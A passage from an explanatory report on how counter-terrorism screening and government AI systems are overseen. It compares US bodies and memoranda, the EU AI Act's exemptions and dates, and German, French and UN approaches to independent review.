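The case for notice is that these people already suffer the consequences and may be able to clear up a mistake in one conversation. The case against it is that an official answer would tell a real suspect something he did not know. If the complaint figures are a guide, only nine of 370 people who think they are on the list are right, so a person's suspicion alone is weak evidence that he is listed. The odds are presumably higher for someone stopped on every trip, but the government has not published that figure. It also can't safely tell only the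 other 361 that they are not on the list, because the nine would infer from its silence that they are.

Delaying notice would meet much of this objection. For example, the law could require notice after a year of repeated extra screening unless the agency persuaded a judge that telling the person would endanger a source or an active investigation. The government could still keep secrets where necessary but would have to justify each one. Even if it requested an exception for all of the nearly 6,000 US persons on the list, and each request took an hour, the work would occupy about four judges for a year.

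## Who checks the systems themselves?

Even a perfect redress procedure handles one person's case at a time, so someone else has to examine the software, its settings and the results across many cases. The timing of that examination matters a great deal.

Take the invented rule that flags passengers who book a one-way trip within three days of departure.

| Timing | What a checker can see | What a checker might compel |
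|---|---|---|
| Before use | The draft rule, tests on old bookings, the reasons for choosing three days | A refusal, or changes before launch |
| During use | Current settings, logs, a sample of flags and of officers' decisions | A correction or a suspension |
| Afterwards | A year of results, complaints, suspects the rule is known to have missed | Deletion of data, or only an answer to a public report |

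Someone who reviews a system before it is used can't know how officers will treat its flags. An auditor can find out a year later, but by then officers have already questioned the travellers it flagged. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), a case about the mass interception of communications, the European Court of Human Rights required independent authorisation before an operation, supervision during it and independent review afterwards, but few counter-terrorism systems have all three.

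### The American oversight board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board mostly checks systems during and after their use. Congress allowed it up to five members, no more than three of them from one party, and gave it access to classified records. It can interview officials and, if a private company refuses to hand over documents, ask the attorney general for a subpoena.

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can't order an agency to do anything. In January 2014 it concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no adequate legal basis. It also found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. Collection continued until Congress replaced the programme the following year. The board's report probably helped to persuade Congress, but a body with the power to suspend the programme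 could have stopped it at once.

Much of what the board learns also stays secret. It spent years examining how US Customs and Border Protection uses passenger name records, including any pattern-based targeting and data mining. According to *Oversight Reports*, PCLOB's web page listing its work, the board closed the project with a letter in July 2024, after the agency had made "substantive changes" that reduced the risk to Americans' privacy. The board's summary does not describe the changes, so travellers may well be better off, but they have to rely on the board's assessment.

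That was easier when the board had members from both parties. In January 2025 President Trump pressed its three Democrats to resign and then removed them, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that their removal was unlawful. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes his reasoning that members whom a president could dismiss at will would be "beholden to the very authority" they oversee. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order that July while the government appealed.

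LeBlanc and Felten's position has since weakened. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies from dismissal, as explained in the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. That case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, whose members had explicit statutory protection. The oversight board's statute has no such clause, and Walton had to infer that protection from the board's purpose. LeBlanc and Felten can still argue that a board that only gives advice differs from a commission that enforces the law.

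### What one member can publish

The board needs three members to conduct oversight business. Its staff have kept publishing under rules that the full board adopted in October 2024. In April 2026, shortly before Section 702 was due to expire, they issued a report on the law, which lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. They found that recent reforms had improved compliance, and warned that the FBI might miss threats if it searched the data for information about Americans too rarely.

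Critics told Nextgov that this was neither a multi-member body nor an independent one. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the result "a BethCLOB report". Williams had also written an opinion article, listed on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, urging Congress to renew the law. The board replied by pointing to the 2024 rules, which settle whether staff may publish but not whether the board is independent. When the board had several members, those who disagreed could attach their own statements, as LeBlanc and Felten did more than once, but Williams is now the only member.

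Some of the work since then has been critical of the agencies. In 2026 the staff examined how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats and concluded that the process lacked rigour and did little to determine where resources went. That report is classified apart from a summary, and its published criticism is mainly about effectiveness. The staff have also published reports on TSA's facial recognition, the FBI's use of open-source information, and government efforts against disinformation on social media. None of the reports the board has listed since losing its quorum deals specifically with the FBI's tip score or the rules for screening passengers.

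The EU lets companies send personal data to the United States partly because the board reviews the safeguards on American intelligence gathering. Williams met the EU's justice commissioner about this role in July 2026.

### American rules for government AI

The current rules for ordinary government systems are in M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 to replace a Biden-era one. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects on privacy and civil liberties. The agency must also train staff, provide human oversight and offer some way to appeal.

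The agency does nearly all of this checking itself. Langevin (2026) explains in *Who Governs Government AI?* that a reviewer may work for the same agency but must not have helped develop the system. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's operations, and must report the waiver to the budget office. Limited pilot projects are exempt from the full requirements. The Department of Homeland Security has not disclosed whether it has granted any waivers. The Biden memorandum had also required agencies to notify affected people and, for some systems, let them opt out. An opt-out would make little sense for a terrorism screen.

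Agencies have some room to interpret the words "principal basis". The FBI could argue that its tip score only puts calls in order and that an examiner makes the decision, even though a low score can keep a call waiting.

M-25-21 does not apply to national-security systems. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) set separate rules for those. An accompanying framework banned some uses and required extra checks for others, such as classifying somebody as a known or suspected terrorist.

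Those rules no longer apply. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the Biden memorandum and its associated guidance. It ordered officials to write a new governance policy by 3 September and to keep it consistent with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". They do not have to publish the policy. A classified annex had the same deadline.

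The new memorandum forbids using AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech, and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for respecting civil liberties. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it gives agencies no framework for doing so. The criticism is fair, because the ban on unlawful surveillance only repeats existing law, and an agency head who wants to comply needs to know what to test and who must approve the result. The missing policy might specify both, if it is detailed enough.

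According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the Biden approach sent advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary tests, whereas Trump's brings testing in-house and makes reliability a term of the contract. In-house testers know the mission and can see classified data, but they work for the people who want to use the system.

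Another clause requires agencies to make sure that no supplier can switch off or degrade an AI system they depend on. This keeps suppliers from disabling software during an operation, but it also stops a company that discovers misuse from cutting off the service.

Congress could create a stronger check by statute. *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* (Bloch-Wehba, 2026) calls for independent oversight and wider coverage under the Privacy Act of 1974, the main American law on government records about individuals.

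### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption covers private contractors as well as intelligence services if the purpose qualifies. Its legal basis is the EU treaty, which leaves national security to the member states. The Act doesn't define national security, so in practice a government is the first to judge whether its own systems are exempt.

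The Act covers ordinary policing, including police work against terrorism. It bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or an assessment of their personality. It allows software that helps an official assess a person's involvement in a crime, if the assessment already rests on objective facts linked to that crime. Many other police and border systems are classed as "high-risk", which means they are allowed but must meet requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight. A public body must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

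Suppose a company sells a model that scores people from their travel, phone and payment records. The code is identical for every customer.

| Customer and use | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Intelligence service choosing whom to watch | Exempt |
| Police predicting future attackers from profiles alone | Banned |
| Police assessing a suspect whom verifiable facts already link to a plot | Usually high-risk |
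| Border agency rating the security risk of visa applicants | High-risk |
| Financial intelligence unit analysing reports from banks | Generally not high-risk |

The exemption legally depends on the system's purpose, though the customer's identity usually indicates what that is. If the intelligence service also lets the police use the model for criminal investigations, the use is no longer exclusively for national security and the exemption ends. If the service runs the model alone and passes the police a list of names, it is much less clear whether the exemption applies. The police have used no AI themselves, and the service may not tell them where the names came from.

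A European police force that scored 200,000 young men the way the Israeli agency's model did would probably break the AI Act's ban, since the men had done nothing yet. The Act would not stop an intelligence service from doing the same.

Older systems may fall outside the Act for a different reason. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it might not cover a simple watchlist match or the three-day booking rule. In *Ligue des droits humains* the Court of Justice barred self-learning software from passenger screening, which made it more likely that the AI Act does not apply there. The screening rules must still meet the Court's own conditions.

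Outsiders will learn little from the register of high-risk systems, because police, migration and border entries go into a section closed to the public but open to regulators. Under the 2026 amendments, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about a system through the regulator that supervises it, and the regulator must request them from the maker or user if necessary. These bodies still need to know which system to ask about.

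### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The ban on predicting crime from profiles has applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The duties for police and border systems now start on 2 December 2027.

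A system already in use by then is covered only if its makers significantly change the design. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A police force that bought a risk-scoring tool in 2025 could therefore use it for about five years before the high-risk rules applied.

The EU's own large databases have even longer to comply. Those in service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030, according to the consolidated text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. These databases include the travel authorisation system ETIAS. If ETIAS starts before the 2027 cut-off, any AI in it could screen visitors for more than three years without meeting the Act's requirements, although the ETIAS law has its own safeguards.

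### A treaty with the same gap

In 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a convention on AI that countries outside Europe can also join. Countries that join must make sure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must provide remedies and some form of independent oversight.

A state does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. The exemption comes with an "understanding" that such activities will respect international law, including human rights law. This understanding is weaker than a duty to allow inspection of the system, but it prevents a government from treating the exemption as permission to ignore rights. The convention also binds only the states that ratify it.

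European states have older obligations that are harder to avoid under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention applies to intelligence services, which is why Britain had to defend its interception regime in *Big Brother Watch*. But courts usually review a secret programme years after it began, and often only because someone leaked it.

### Germany limits the analysis itself

National constitutions can go further than either AI law, as Germany's did in a 2023 case about police software. Hesse and Hamburg had passed laws that let their police combine data from separate databases and search it for connections. Police in Hesse were already doing this thousands of times a year, with a platform built on Palantir software. The data could cover victims, witnesses and people who had merely been near a crime.

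The Federal Constitutional Court held both states' provisions unconstitutional in *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). Combining old records can produce new knowledge about a person, so it intrudes on privacy even if the police collected every record lawfully. The seriousness of the intrusion depends on how much data the police use, what kind it is and how freely the software may search it. Self-learning software counts as particularly intrusive.

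The police legally need at least an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty before they can run a wide analysis that builds profiles of people. They can use a narrow search on weaker grounds if the law itself limits the data and the method. If an informant names a man who is planning to attack a station next week, the police could probably run the wide analysis, but they could not run it on everyone in a city to see who looks suspicious.

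The ruling has no exemption for national security because it rests on the constitution. DSK's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023), the response from Germany's data protection authorities, addresses the intelligence services as well as the police. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the civil liberties group behind the Hamburg complaint, pointed out that the ruling also affected other states that had similar software or planned to buy it.

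Hamburg's provision became void immediately. Hesse had until the end of September 2023 to write a new one, which it did, and its police kept the platform. Bavaria passed its own law in 2024 and Baden-Württemberg in 2025, the same year the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte challenged the Bavarian law. Police could therefore still use this kind of software after the ruling, but state parliaments had to decide in public which data police may combine and for what purpose. Those choices might otherwise have been left to a contractor or a police project team.

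A court that reviews a statute doesn't inspect the software, but a 2013 ruling by the same German court partly addresses this. It requires data protection authorities to check the country's counter-terrorism database regularly, at intervals of no more than about two years, because people in it seldom learn enough to complain. These checks happen after the event, but they don't depend on a lawsuit or a leak.

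### France requires permission first

French intelligence services can have software search communications data across a telecoms network for patterns that may reveal a terrorist threat. The data include who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. Parliament allowed this in 2015, and the press called the systems "black boxes".

An agency must ask the prime minister for permission to run a particular algorithm. An independent commission, the CNCTR, gives an opinion on the request. Its nine members are four parliamentarians, four judges from the two highest courts and one technical expert. The commission examines the algorithm's design, the kinds of data it will use and the safeguards against flagging too many people. The first permission lasts two months.

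The software does not initially identify anyone. If it flags a pattern, the service needs separate permission to identify the person, again after an opinion from the commission. The service then has 60 days to use the data and must destroy them unless they confirm a threat. To renew the algorithm, the service must report how many flags it produced and how relevant they were. Few American or EU rules require such a report, which comes close to providing the precision figure that outsiders usually lack.

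The commission has permanent access to the algorithms and must be told of any change to them, so it also checks them during use. At first the prime minister could overrule it. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that this kind of automated analysis is allowed only when there is a serious threat to national security and when a court or an independent body with binding powers can effectively review it. France changed its law in 2021. If the prime minister now approves a request against the commission's advice, the case goes straight to the Conseil d'État, which has 24 hours to rule, and the service normally has to wait for the ruling.

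The president of parliament's intelligence delegation told a hearing at the Assemblée nationale that the 2015 law had been a major turning point in the control of intelligence techniques. But its safeguards have not kept the algorithms to their original purpose. Parliament first allowed them only against terrorism, then extended them in 2024, on a trial basis, to foreign interference.

The constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, accepted the original scheme in 2015 but has become stricter about the data. In June 2025 it struck down provisions of a drug-trafficking law that dealt with the algorithms. It objected to the analysis of full web addresses, which can reveal what someone read as well as which site they visited. The commission could not have imposed that limit itself, because it must apply the laws parliament passes.

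The commission also oversees only the techniques that services use to gather information, and does not decide whom officials put on the FSPRT watchlist or how they rank people there. A suspect may therefore get two rounds of independent review before an algorithm reveals his name, but none when an official moves him up the list.

### The UN's proposals and the case for speed

In 2010 Martin Scheinin, then the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, set out 35 good practices for overseeing intelligence services. He recommended that at least one civilian body be independent of both the services and the government, with the power to start its own investigations and full access to the information it needs. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, who later held the post, argued in 2023 that governments had used counter-terrorism to justify new surveillance technology under weaker human-rights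 standards. She wanted states to regulate the technology's sale and transfer as well as its use. Regulating sale and transfer would matter most for countries that receive a finished system from abroad.

These proposals are not binding, but they are a useful standard for comparison. The American board has had the access Scheinin wanted, but its members have not been protected from dismissal. The French commission meets more of the standard, although its powers do not extend to the services' own files.

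Governments reply that outside control takes time and risks exposing secrets. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum said the Biden rules had burdened the adoption of AI, and that accountability should come from the chain of command, which runs from voters through the president to the person using the system. Elected leaders have a stronger claim than an unelected board to decide how much risk the public should bear. But voters can hold a president responsible only for what they know about, and they are unlikely to hear about a badly chosen threshold in a classified system.

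The worry about delay is reasonable. France passed its law in July 2015, but the first algorithm was not in use until October 2017. In between, gunmen and bombers killed 130 people in Paris, and a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice. Part of the delay was technical, and nobody can say whether an algorithm would have helped. Still, a service that believed in the technology would have struggled to defend the wait to the victims' families.

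Speed matters most in urgent decisions about particular suspects, and is a weaker reason to skip the review of a system that will run for ten years. In emergencies, a law could let an agency use a new system for 14 days while reviewers examine it, with the permission lapsing automatically unless they approve it by then.
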